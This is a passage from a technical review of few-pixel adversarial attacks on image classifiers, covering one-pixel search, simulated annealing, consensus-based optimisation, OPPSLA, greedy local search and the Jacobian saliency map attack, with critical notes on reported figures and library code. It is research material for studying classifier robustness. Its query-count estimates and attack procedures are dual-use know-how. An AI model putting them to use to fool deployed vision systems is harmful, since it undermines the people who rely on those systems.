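| Same colour on a random neighbour | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same colour on a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

LeNet is a small early convolutional network. The 33% for ResNet is close to Su and colleagues' average of 29.7% on the original test set.

A neighbour of a working pixel was seven to ten times as likely to work as a random pixel, so working pixels cluster. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the regions of the image that individual neurons respond to, and not in single pixels. That is probably too strong, because two thirds of the neighbours failed even though adjacent pixels share nearly all their receptive fields. A filter has a different weight for each position it covers, so moving the change by one pixel can alter its effect a lot.

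If 3.1% to 4.9% of random positions work with the same colour, a vulnerable CIFAR-10 image has on average 32 to 50 such positions out of 1,024. Some very fragile images probably raise this average, and many others may have only one or two such positions. Still, an attacker who finds a pixel that lowers the true class's score without changing the label has good reason to try the pixels around it next.

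### Larger images and vision transformers

Success rates fall as images get larger, but the experiments don't isolate size as the cause. *Pixle* (2022) ran Su and colleagues' attack with five pixels and about 5,100 queries per image. The attack succeeded on 64.7% and 84.5% of CIFAR-10 images for two networks, but on only 21.0% and 31.9% of images from TinyImageNet, which has 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. Five pixels make up 0.49% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.12% of a TinyImageNet image. The networks and the number of classes also differed, and the search had to cover four times as many positions with the same number of queries. Shrinking the same photographs to several sizes and attacking the same type of network would separate these causes. Depth may also matter, since Morshed and colleagues expect shallow networks to be more vulnerable.

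There is much less evidence for vision transformers. A typical transformer cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets all patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. It may be less sensitive to a single changed pixel than a convolutional network, because the pixel enters through only one patch, mixed with 255 others, whereas several overlapping filter positions pick it up in a convolutional network. It may also be more sensitive, because attention can pass the change to every other patch in the first layer, while a convolutional network needs many layers to carry it across the image.

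It is still an open question whether patches protect against a single changed pixel. Transformers don't seem to be immune to few-pixel attacks. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested a defence on four ImageNet networks, including the transformers ViT and DeiT, and report that it raised robust accuracy against these attacks by 44%. The undefended networks must have had a lot of room for improvement, but the 44% is an overall figure, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness was in the transformers.

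### Trying every pixel

On small images, an attacker can simply try every corner-coloured candidate. For a CIFAR-10 image this takes at most 8,192 queries, whether or not the attack succeeds, which is fewer than differential evolution needed on average for a successful attack. If every candidate fails, the search has also proved that no single corner-coloured pixel fools the classifier on that image, which differential evolution cannot do.

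Trying every candidate has two more advantages. The attacker needs only the top label, to see when it changes. One pass also covers every target class, because recording the label after each query shows which of the nine wrong classes a corner-coloured pixel can produce. Su and colleagues instead ran a separate search for each class.

In practice an untargeted attacker stops at the first success. By the formula above, the expected cost in random order is about 4,100 queries if one candidate works and 200 if 40 do. The number of candidates grows with the image, however:

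| Image | Pixels | 8 corner values | 27 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 27,648 |
| STL-10 | 9,216 | 73,728 | 248,832 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 50,176 | 401,408 | 1,354,752 |

At ImageNet size, the 40,000 queries that Su and colleagues allowed would cover only a tenth of the 401,408 corner candidates. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, point out that this total is also the most queries a more sophisticated method should need. If an attack uses only corner values and needs more queries than that, it would be better to try every candidate.

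Corner values can miss a pixel that works only with an intermediate colour, because the margin does not change linearly with a pixel's colour over such a large range. If it did, its lowest value would always be at a corner. Suppose that raising a grey pixel's value from 0 to 0.6 lowers the margin from 0.2 to −0.1, and that raising it further to 1 brings the margin back up to 0.3. Black and white both leave the label correct, but a mid-grey of 0.6 changes it. Adding one middle level per channel gives the 27 colours in the table, and on CIFAR-10 this finer search still stays under the 40,000-query limit of one evolutionary search.

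It is unclear how many vulnerable images are missed by trying only corner values. Su and colleagues' later experiments changed colours by only 19 to 25 levels. They show that intermediate colours can work, but not that corner values would have failed on the same images. Only a verifier, a program that proves a network's answer correct for every allowed input, could rule out all the remaining colours. The programme of SPLASH 2023, a programming languages conference, lists Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler Cohen's verifier for few-pixel attacks.

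Exhaustive search can also serve as the first stage of an attack on several pixels. If the classifier returns scores, the attacker can rank all the candidates by how far they lower the margin. CornerSearch does this, then combines the best candidates.

### Simulated annealing

On large images the attacker has to leave most candidates untried, so the order of the search matters. Differential evolution keeps hundreds of candidates in play. Simulated annealing keeps one and changes it step by step. If a change lowers the objective, for example the probability of the true class, the search accepts it. If the change raises the objective by $\Delta E$, the search accepts it with probability

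$$e^{-\Delta E / T},$$

where the "temperature" $T$ starts high and falls over time. At $T = 0.05$, a step that makes things worse by 0.02 has a 67% chance of acceptance. At $T = 0.005$, the chance is 2%. The search thus wanders widely at first and later settles into the best region it has found.

In *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Agrawal and Manocha (2022) compared a refined version of this method with the differential evolution attack in torchattacks. Despite the title, they changed 25 pixels. They attacked a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet images, with a limit of 15,000 queries per image. The network classified 83 of the unaltered images correctly. It still classified 72 correctly after the differential evolution attack and 13 after simulated annealing. Averaged over all the images, simulated annealing used 3,598 queries and differential evolution used 11,032.

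The difference is too large to be chance, even with only 100 images, but it may be due as much to the settings as to the algorithm. A 25-pixel candidate has 125 numbers, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many candidates the evolutionary search kept or whether they tuned it for a problem of that size. They suggest that simulated annealing is better suited to the discrete choice of a pixel, and that differential evolution wastes queries by exploring the whole image when the influential pixels lie close together. The second explanation fits the clusters that Vargas and Su found.

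Zhou and colleagues also tried to give the search a better starting point. They used StrAttack, which finds structured changes across an image, to mark promising areas, then inverted the colours of randomly chosen pixels there. They describe the whole attack as black-box and count only five extra queries for this step. Five queries are far too few to estimate how 150,528 input values affect the output, so StrAttack almost certainly used the network's gradients, which requires white-box access. The step hardly matters, though, because in their comparison the network classified 11 images correctly with it and 13 with a random start, which needs no gradients.

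### Consensus-based optimisation

Roith and colleagues tested a real one-pixel attack on ImageNet. Their method, consensus-based optimisation, keeps a group of candidates called particles, each with a position and a colour. From all the particles $x^{(n)}$ it computes a weighted average, the consensus point

$$c = \frac{\sum_n x^{(n)} e^{-\alpha f(x^{(n)})}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x^{(n)})}},$$

where $f$ is the objective, here the margin. With $\alpha = 10$, three particles with margins of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would get weights of 2%, 12% and 87%. Each particle then moves towards the consensus point and takes a random step. The further it is from that point in a given coordinate, the larger the random step in that coordinate, so distant particles keep exploring while those near the consensus refine what they have.

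Averaging pixel positions is odd, since the pixel halfway between two effective ones may be useless. It makes more sense when $\alpha$ is large, because the consensus point then lies close to the best particle. It also helps that effective pixels cluster. Roith and colleagues raise or lower $\alpha$ during the search and use 50 particles, only 10 of which are due for a new query in each step.

They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on each of three convolutional networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries on Inception V3 and VGG-16 and 40,000 on AlexNet:

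| | Inception V3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, consensus-based | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Success rate, differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Success rate, single candidate with large random jumps | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Success rate, natural evolution strategy | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Median queries, consensus-based | 260 | 285 | 310 |
| Median queries, differential evolution | 503 | 386 | 785 |

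The medians cover only successful attacks. Consensus-based optimisation and differential evolution succeeded on almost exactly the same share of images, but the consensus-based method usually needed fewer queries when it succeeded. This advantage nearly disappears for an attacker with many images, because both methods use the full query budget on the 85% to 93% of images where they fail. Counting all runs, both averaged about 9,300 queries per image on Inception V3 and 34,500 on AlexNet.

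The single-candidate method needed a median of 18 to 28 queries when it succeeded, far fewer than the others. Roith and colleagues warn that this does not mean it is more efficient, because it succeeded on far fewer images and the other methods' averages include harder cases.

The natural evolution strategy did worst. It estimates a gradient from small random changes to its current candidate, and with Roith and colleagues' usual settings a typical change moves the position by only about a fifth of a pixel. Most of its samples would therefore land on the same pixel and provide a little information about the colour but none about where else to look.

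Su and colleagues' differential evolution attack on AlexNet had a success rate of 16.04% and needed an average of 25,600 queries per success. Roith and colleagues used an implementation of differential evolution from Nevergrad, a library of gradient-free optimisers, and reached 15.4% with an average of 3,871 queries. Roith and colleagues attacked different images, and their setup may differ in other ways. Their formula, as printed, adds the new colour to the old one and so can only brighten a pixel, although they consider negative values elsewhere. But a more than sixfold reduction in queries with the same type of algorithm suggests that much of the original query count came from settings such as the population of 400 and the late stopping rule. A new method that needs fewer queries than Su and colleagues' attack is therefore not necessarily more efficient than differential evolution.

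### OPPSLA: learning the order of the search

All of these searches start from scratch on every image, though the places and colours that work on one image may be a guide to the next. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) uses earlier images to learn a good order for the search. Its system, OPPSLA, automatically writes a short attack program that works through a list of candidate pixel-colour pairs and reorders the list after every failed query. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen fix the program's overall structure, called a sketch, and OPPSLA fills in the conditions that determine how to reorder the list.

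A condition can depend on the image's pixels and on the classifier's output. One invented example is "if the probability of the true class fell by more than 0.05, move the same colour on the neighbouring pixels to the front of the list". Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 0.62 probability of being a cat. The program tries white at position (14, 17), and the probability drops to 0.51. The label is still "cat", but the drop of 0.11 meets the condition, so the program next tries white on the adjacent pixels. At (15, 17) the cat probability falls to 0.46 and "dog" rises to 0.49, so the label changes and the attack succeeds. Another condition might move the remaining colours for a pixel to the back of the list if the first one had no effect.

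If the list contains all the corner values, an OPPSLA program that goes through the whole list finds the same vulnerable images as exhaustive search, whatever the order, and finds them sooner when its conditions are good. Differential evolution, by contrast, can stop before trying some promising pixels or query almost the same candidate several times.

OPPSLA searches over programs to find good conditions, much as simulated annealing searches over pixels. In the journal article of the same name (2023), Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen describe a random search modelled on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes a random change and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on the result. Each proposal changes a program's conditions, with the aim of reducing the number of queries the program needs on a set of training images.

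Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested OPPSLA on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They report a success rate at least as good as the best earlier attacks, often with an order of magnitude fewer queries. They also extended it to attacks that change a few pixels and try to use as few as possible. They want fewer queries because many real attackers can submit only a few thousand, which isn't enough for an exhaustive search even on CIFAR-10. However, the size of OPPSLA's advantage depends a lot on which implementation of differential evolution it is compared with, because the number of queries that method needs varies so much with its settings.

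Learning the program also takes queries. Testing 200 candidate programs on 100 training images, at 300 queries per image, would take six million. An attacker who needs one adversarial image would need fewer queries with exhaustive search, while one who plans to attack thousands of images can spread the six million over all of them. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen found that a program learned on one classifier also works on others, so the attacker could learn it on a surrogate model, which they can query without limit, and query the real classifier only in the final searches. Unlike an adversarial image copied from a surrogate, the program still adapts to the real classifier's outputs, so a poor match between the two models would require extra queries but wouldn't necessarily make the attack fail.

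## Greedy local search over pixels

Searching for a single pixel that changes the classifier's prediction fails on most images, so the attacker has to change several pixels together. The attacker can't try every combination, because a CIFAR-10 image offers about 3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five pixels and set each of their colour channels to its minimum or maximum. LocSearchAdv, the local-search attack of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, instead builds up a set a few pixels at a time. In each round the attacker tests many pixels one by one, changes the five that seem most useful, and then looks for the next five near them.

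### One round of the search

The first round starts from a random 10% of the pixel locations, which is 102 on a CIFAR-10 image. For each location, the attacker copies the current image, sets each channel of that pixel to $p$ times its sign, as in RandAdv, and queries the classifier for the probability of the true class. The attacker uses these copies only to rank the pixels.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan put no limit on $p$, so a probe can lie outside the valid range, and they adjust $p$ during the search. They raise it when the true class's average probability over the last round's chosen probes is close to one, because a weak probe barely changes a very confident network's output and the ranking would then depend on tiny differences. They lower it when that average is low, for example below 0.3.

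The attacker next takes the $t = 5$ pixels whose probes lowered the true class's probability most and changes them for good, using a different rule. Each channel value $v$ becomes

$$
c(v) = \begin{cases} rv + (U - L) & \text{if } rv < L \\ rv - (U - L) & \text{if } rv > U \\ rv & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}
$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest valid values and $r = 3/2$. A value that would leave the valid range wraps round to the other end. If the range runs from −0.5 to 0.5, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.3, while 0.4 becomes 0.6 and wraps to −0.4.

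With these limits, values between −1/3 and 1/3 move by at most a sixth of the range and all others move by at least three quarters of it, so a mid-grey pixel hardly changes and a bright one turns dark. The later conference version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2017), justifies the wrapping by saying that it keeps values closer to the originals than simple rounding does. If simple rounding means clipping, the example contradicts this, since clipping 0.6 to 0.5 would move the pixel by 0.1 and wrapping moves it by 0.8.

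The probe and the final change can also move a pixel's value in opposite directions. The probe makes a bright pixel brighter (if $p$ is large enough), but the wrapped update makes it dark. In a linear model, if brightening a pixel lowers the true class's score, darkening it raises the score. The attack still works well on small images, so the probe probably mainly finds pixels the network is sensitive to, whether they get brighter or darker.

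After changing the five pixels, the attacker queries the new image and stops if the true class is no longer among the top $k$ labels (with $k = 1$, this is ordinary misclassification). Otherwise, the candidates for the next round are all the pixels in a square extending $d = 5$ pixels in every direction from each of the five. In their experiments, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also bar a changed pixel from selection for the next 30 rounds, so that the search doesn't keep returning to the most sensitive pixels. The search stops after 150 rounds, so it can change at most 750 pixels.

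The attack proposes changes greedily but has no acceptance step, so it keeps all five changes even if together they raise the true class's probability.

### A sorting error in the pseudocode

As printed, the algorithm would choose the wrong pixels. It defines a probe's score as the probability of the true class, sorts the scores in descending order and takes the first five. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.90, and probing four pixels gives 0.88, 0.61, 0.74 and 0.91. The aim is to lower the probability, so the second pixel is the best choice, but the printed rule would start with the fourth, which makes the network more confident. The order is correct in the paper's explanation, where pixels that cause a larger decrease are more useful.

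The 2017 version keeps the descending order. For targeted attacks, it scores pixels by the target class's probability and sorts them in ascending order, which is also backwards. Both orders are correct if "score" means the drop in probability caused by the probe. An untargeted attack then starts with the pixels that most reduce the true class's probability, and a targeted attack starts with those that most increase the target's probability (a negative drop). The original code probably computed this drop, since an attack that chose the least useful pixels would be unlikely to reach the reported success rates.

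The AdverTorch library's version, in Royal Bank of Canada's *advertorch / attacks / localsearch.py*, sorts the true class's probabilities in ascending order and takes the lowest five, which is correct for untargeted attacks. In targeted mode, the score is the target class's probability, but the code still sorts in ascending order, so it selects the pixels that help least.

More importantly, AdverTorch's default settings start every round from the original image, unlike the published attack, so changes don't accumulate and the result differs from the original in at most five pixels. The default is ten rounds instead of 150, with at most 128 probes in each, and there is no 30-round exclusion. The code also clips the probes to the valid range before scoring them. With the default $p = 1$, clipping turns each probe into a corner value (except where a channel lies exactly in the middle of its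 range). If a probe alone fools the network, the code keeps it as a result, so this version is partly a one-pixel attack. An option meant to match the Foolbox library makes the changes accumulate.

Foolbox stays closer to the published settings. According to its documentation page *Score-based attacks*, it defaults to $r = 1.5$, $d = 5$, $t = 5$ and 150 rounds, but fixes $p$ at 10 instead of adapting it. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* lists a fix for "a serious bug" in the attack in version 2.1.0, but doesn't describe the bug. Results from earlier Foolbox versions are therefore suspect, and "local search" in a robustness study can mean different attacks depending on the library and its version.

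### How many queries it takes

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report that a successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network took 0.58 seconds on average, but they don't report the number of queries. Running time is a poor guide to the query count because all the probes within a round are independent, so a graphics card can process them in one batch. An attacker who submits images to a remote service one at a time would be far slower.

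The number of queries can be estimated from the share of pixels changed. On CIFAR-10, successful attacks on a Network in Network model changed 3.24% of the pixels, or about 33. At five pixels a round, that takes six or seven rounds. The first round costs 102 probes, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan put the limit for each later one at $2d \times 2d \times t = 500$. The total comes to roughly 3,000 queries, including one per round to check the new image. The same calculation gives much larger numbers for larger images:

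| | Pixels changed | Rounds | Probes in first round | Estimated queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 33 | 7 | 102 | 3,000 |
| STL10, Network in Network | 108 | 22 | 921 | 11,000 |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 216 | 43 | 5,017 | 26,000 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 276 | 55 | 5,017 | 32,000 |

These estimates are more likely too high than too low. A square that reaches five pixels each way is 11 pixels wide and contains 121 pixels, not 100, so the strict limit is 605 probes a round. On a CIFAR-10 image, though, the edges cut off parts of many squares, so the average one contains about 101 pixels. Five squares placed at random would also overlap and cover only about 400 different pixels, reducing the CIFAR-10 total to about 2,400. Squares around neighbouring pixels would overlap even more.

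In the 2017 version, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan write that the number of changed pixels bounds the average number of queries, but that can't be right for the algorithm they describe. The first round alone uses 102 probes to change five pixels.

All these figures cover only successful attacks. A failed attack on CIFAR-10 runs for 150 rounds and could use about 75,000 queries. The attack failed on only 2.5% of the attacked images, but counting those at 75,000 queries each would raise the average from 3,000 queries to about 4,800.

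### Success on small and large images

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report the error rate on the whole test set after the attack, which includes images that the network already got wrong. Removing those gives the success rate:

| Network (without batch normalisation) | Error before | Error after | Success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 16.54% | 97.89% | 97.5% | 3.24% |
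| CIFAR-10, VGG | 19.79% | 97.98% | 97.5% | 2.99% |
| STL10, Network in Network | 35.47% | 52.65% | 26.6% | 1.17% |
| STL10, VGG | 43.91% | 59.38% | 27.6% | 1.09% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 84.6% | 0.43% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 47.9% | 0.55% |

The correction matters most on ImageNet, where the network misclassified 58% of the images before the attack. The 93.59% error rate after the attack therefore overstates the attack's effect more than the similar CIFAR-10 figure does.

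The attack did much better on ImageNet than on the smaller STL10 images, so image size doesn't fully explain the pattern. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the true class often has only a modest lead. After successful attacks on VGG CNN-S, the winning wrong class had an average probability of just 0.29, against 0.56 and 0.52 on the two STL10 networks. Changing the prediction on ImageNet may therefore take a much smaller shift in the probabilities than on STL10. Depth could also matter, since VGG-19 is much deeper than CNN-S and held up far better.

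Pushing the true class out of the top $k$ labels gets harder as $k$ grows. On CIFAR-10, the success rate falls from 97.5% for $k = 1$ to 79% for $k = 2$, 69% for $k = 3$ and 59% for $k = 4$, while the average number of changed pixels rises from 33 to 74. The attack can use the same objective for each $k$ because it lowers the true class's probability without targeting a particular wrong class.

For targeted attacks, the 2017 version maximises the target class's probability instead. The success rate on CIFAR-10 averaged about 40% over the ten possible targets, ranging from 20.91% for "frog" to 71.60% for "bird". The attack changed 26 to 69 pixels on average, depending on the target. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack reached at most 6% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, so changing more pixels helps a great deal, although the attacks were tested on different networks.

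### The comparison with FGSM

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan conclude that local search is more effective than FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, even though FGSM needs white-box access. These are some of their results, again converted to success rates:

| | Local search | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network, with batch normalisation | 97.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, with batch normalisation | 97.2% | 0% |
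| CIFAR-10, VGG, without | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| STL10, VGG, without | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| MNIST, Network in Network, with batch normalisation | 91.4% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 84.6% | 65.3% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 47.9% | 72.1% |

FGSM takes only one step, which makes it a weak baseline. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ran it for every possible label and kept the best result, but on CIFAR-10 that means at most ten gradients per image, while local search may use thousands of queries. To choose the step size, they tried values from 0.07 upwards and kept 0.2, the smallest at which FGSM became competitive with their own attack. Larger steps would have fooled the networks more often but changed the images more. Because they stopped where the two attacks performed similarly, the comparison gives little evidence about which is stronger. Plotting success against step size would have been more informative.

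The zeros are harder to accept, because even random noise would normally cause a few borderline images to be misclassified. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values to a standard mean and spread, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that it makes networks somewhat more resilient. On the batch-normalised VGG network for CIFAR-10, the error rate after FGSM was 11.62%, exactly the rate without any attack, and no image changed from right to wrong. The same happened with the batch-normalised VGG networks for STL10, SVHN (a set of house-number photographs) and MNIST. A gradient of exactly zero for every label would produce this result, because its sign is also zero and FGSM would leave the image unchanged.

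Resilience is a poor explanation, since local search fooled the same CIFAR-10 network on 97% of images. Gradient masking is possible, but a fault in the gradient computation seems more likely. Batch normalisation doesn't generally stop FGSM. In *BreakingBED*, Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) attacked batch-normalised ResNets using the statistics stored during training, as one should at test time. The weakest of their four FGSM strengths on ImageNet cut accuracy from 75.43% to 22.18% on ResNet50 and from 69.00% to 12.82% on ResNet18.

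The step size is also a problem on other datasets. Local search changed 2.24% of the pixels in MNIST images, and the average change over all pixels was 0.20, so the altered pixels moved by about nine units on average. The normalised MNIST values therefore spanned at least about nine units, and FGSM's step of 0.2 covered about 2% of that range or less. This is probably the main reason FGSM's success rate on MNIST was only 1.3%.

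On ImageNet, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan set the FGSM step to 1 because the ImageNet networks used different preprocessing. By the same arithmetic, local search moved each value it altered by 67 to 98 units, which suggests a scale of about 0 to 255. On that scale, FGSM changed each value by a single level, and it still succeeded on 65% to 72% of the images.

Excluding the batch-normalised networks, local search had a higher success rate than FGSM on seven of the remaining ten. FGSM did much better on the other three, which were the two STL10 networks and VGG-19. The experiment shows that an attacker with score-based access can fool small-image classifiers by changing about 3% of the pixels, but it doesn't establish that local search beats gradient attacks.

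Local search did much worse in Vemparala and colleagues' own test. They attacked CIFAR-10 ResNets and called a network broken once its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. With an amplitude of 16, local search broke none of the networks in 200 iterations, while PGD broke the standard ResNet20 within five. By the same criterion, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's attack broke all their CIFAR-10 networks. If the amplitude limited each colour change to 16 of 255 levels, the test ruled out the large changes that few-pixel attacks depend on, so it doesn't refute the earlier results.

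### Overlap with saliency maps, and transfer

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe each round as an implicit approximation to the gradient. To check this, they compared the chosen pixels with a saliency map, which ranks pixels by how strongly the true class's probability reacts to a tiny change:

$$M_{x,y} = \max_b \left| \frac{\partial F_y(I)}{\partial I(b, x, y)} \right|$$

Here $F_y$ is the probability of the true class and $b$ runs over the colour channels. Adversarial saliency maps, used in the Jacobian attack, extend this idea to a target class. On ImageNet, the 10% of pixels with the highest saliency contained just over 23% of the pixels that local search had changed, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

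In an image with about 200 changed pixels, 46 are salient, compared with 20 expected by chance. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan calculate that the difference is about six standard deviations. But their test treats the 200 choices as independent, and they aren't, because the search picks pixels near earlier ones. Salient pixels also tend to lie together, so one lucky start can produce many matches. The overlap is probably real, but less certain than it would be if the choices were independent.

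The overlap is also modest, since 77% of the chosen pixels lie outside the most salient tenth. Random sampling in the first round doesn't explain this, because a random 10% of an ImageNet image includes about 500 of the most salient pixels and the attack needs only five. The two methods probably measure different things. Saliency describes the effect of a tiny change in either direction on the original image, whereas a probe makes a large change in one direction and, from the second round on, makes it to an already altered image. Local search finds some of the pixels that a gradient would identify, but it isn't a substitute for the gradient that requires less computation.

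The attack's images also fool some networks that the attacker never queried. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan trained several variants of their CIFAR-10 Network in Network model, changing the learning rate, filter sizes or number of layers. Between 25% and 43% of the adversarial images made for the original network also fooled a variant. The variants would have misclassified some of these images even without the perturbation, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan don't mention subtracting them, so the share caused by the attack may be lower. The variants also all belong to one family of networks, which favours transfer.

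### Where greedy search gets stuck

The search ranks pixels one at a time, so it can miss pixels that work only in combination. Suppose a cat image has a "cat" probability of 0.80 and the attacker may change two pixels. Changing pixel A alone lowers the probability to 0.70, B alone to 0.78 and C alone to 0.79. Changing B and C together lowers it to 0.40, but a greedy attacker changes A first, gets 0.68 by adding B or 0.69 by adding C, and never tries B and C together. The symbolic-execution study of MNIST digits found pairs of this kind.

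Local search adds a further restriction by looking only near the last five changes. If the random first sample leads it to a mediocre part of the image, it can move away by no more than five pixels a round in each direction, and only if the best probes lie that way. On STL10, successful attacks took about 22 of the 150 allowed rounds on average, yet nearly three quarters of the attacks on the networks without batch normalisation failed. Most of the failed searches probably stalled early, because if they had still been making steady progress, many more should have succeeded in later rounds and raised that average. If so, restarting from a new random sample would use the queries better than running more rounds.

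Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, also object that when pixels are chosen one after another, a poor early choice undermines the later ones. Their CornerSearch ranks the corner-coloured candidates only once, on the original image. It then draws random combinations from the top of the list, favouring the highest entries, and gradually increases the number of pixels until the label changes. No combination depends on an earlier one, so a bad draw wastes only one query.

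CornerSearch changed an average of 2.75 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9.21 on MNIST, compared with the 38.4 and 17.56 that Croce and Hein report for local search. The local search figures equal 3.75% of 1,024 pixels and 2.24% of 784, the percentages that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had published, so Croce and Hein probably converted them instead of running the attack again. Part of the gap comes from the design of local search, which changes five pixels in every round, even when one would be enough, and never checks afterwards which changes were needed. An attacker could restore the changed pixels one by one and keep only the changes needed to fool the classifier. This would take about 33 more queries on a CIFAR-10 image.

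Local search, however, needs fewer queries than CornerSearch. Croce and colleagues put CornerSearch's budget at more than 17,000 queries on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its ranking stage needs 401,408 queries and its second stage can add 200,000, while a successful local search needs an estimated 26,000 to 32,000. It is hard to tell how much of such differences comes from the search method, because each attack also has its own colours, objective and stopping rule. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) still describes the effect of the chosen optimiser on score-based attacks as under-explored.

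## The Jacobian saliency map attack

Papernot and colleagues designed the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) to make a classifier assign an image to a chosen target class $t$. The attack chooses pixels using the derivative of each class score with respect to each pixel. An attacker with white-box access can calculate these derivatives, but one without the weights would have to estimate them. Local search instead probes pixels one by one, because its attacker sees only the classifier's outputs.

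### Scoring pixels and pairs of pixels

For each input value $x_i$, the attacker takes two numbers from the Jacobian:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f_t(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the effect on the target class's score of raising $x_i$ slightly, and $b_i$ is the combined effect on the scores of all the other classes. The adversarial saliency map turns them into a single score for each value. An attacker who wants to raise values uses

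$$S^+_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and one who wants to lower them uses the same map with the signs reversed:

$$S^-_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i > 0 \text{ or } b_i < 0 \\ |a_i|\,b_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A value therefore gets a positive score only if changing it helps the target class and hurts the other classes taken together.

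Papernot and colleagues found that very few pixels meet both conditions, so they score pairs. They add up the two pixels' $a$ values and their $b$ values, and require the sums to have the right signs. For raising pixels $p$ and $q$, the score is

$$-(a_p + a_q)(b_p + b_q).$$

In their example, neither pixel qualifies alone, but the pair does:

| | Effect on target class | Effect on other classes | Score |
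|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The map gives pixel 1 a zero even though it is a very good candidate. Raising it increases the target's score by 5 per unit and the scores of all the other classes by only 0.1 in total. Pairing pixels compensates for this rule, which is too strict for single pixels.

### One round of the attack

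Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search and take the best one.
3. Change both pixels by a fixed amount $\theta$.
4. Drop either pixel from the search if its value is now 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the classifier outputs the target class, the pixel budget has run out or no pixels remain. Otherwise, start again.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, Papernot and colleagues set $\theta$ to +1, which turns each chosen pixel white in a single step. They found that the attack changed more pixels when the steps were smaller. The attacker never undoes a change or checks whether it raised the target's score, so JSMA, like local search, has no acceptance step.

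A toy example from Papernot and colleagues shows how badly a derivative can predict the effect of such a large step. They trained a small network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When the second input is near 0, the derivative is small, but raising that input to 1 would flip the answer. A pixel with a similarly small derivative would get a low score even if turning it white were the best move. Recomputing the derivatives in every round doesn't solve this problem.

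### Probabilities or logits

The map behaves very differently depending on whether $f$ stands for the probabilities $F$ or the logits $Z$. Probabilities always add up to one, so any gain for the target class is a loss for the others:

$$\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}$$

In other words, $b_i = -a_i$. The two conditions become one, and the score for raising a single pixel becomes

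$$S^+_i = \left(\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

whenever the derivative is positive. The map then contains nothing that the target's own derivative doesn't. A pair's score is the square of the two derivatives' sum, so the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest derivatives, and the attacker can find them in one pass without scoring any pairs.

Ranking the pixels by the derivative of $\log F_t$ also gives the same order, because that derivative is $\partial F_t / \partial x_i$ divided by $F_t$, and $F_t$ is the same for every pixel. JSMA on probabilities is therefore a gradient attack on the target's cross-entropy that changes only two pixels at a time.

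Logits don't have to sum to a fixed value. A pixel can raise or lower all ten, so $a_i$ doesn't determine $b_i$, and a pixel can fail either condition while meeting the other. The two-pixel example must use logits, since 5 and 0.1 don't cancel.

Papernot and colleagues write their formulas for the network's output probabilities, but their code uses the logits from the layer just before. They call this the last hidden layer, and it has one neuron per digit. They explain that converting logits to probabilities produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. They add that they need both conditions because the logits don't sum to one.

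The use of logits also explains why the attack needed pairs of pixels. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) defines the map with probabilities, but explains the pair search by the other classes' derivatives, which often rule out a single pixel. That can happen with logits, but with probabilities any pixel that passes the first condition also passes the second.

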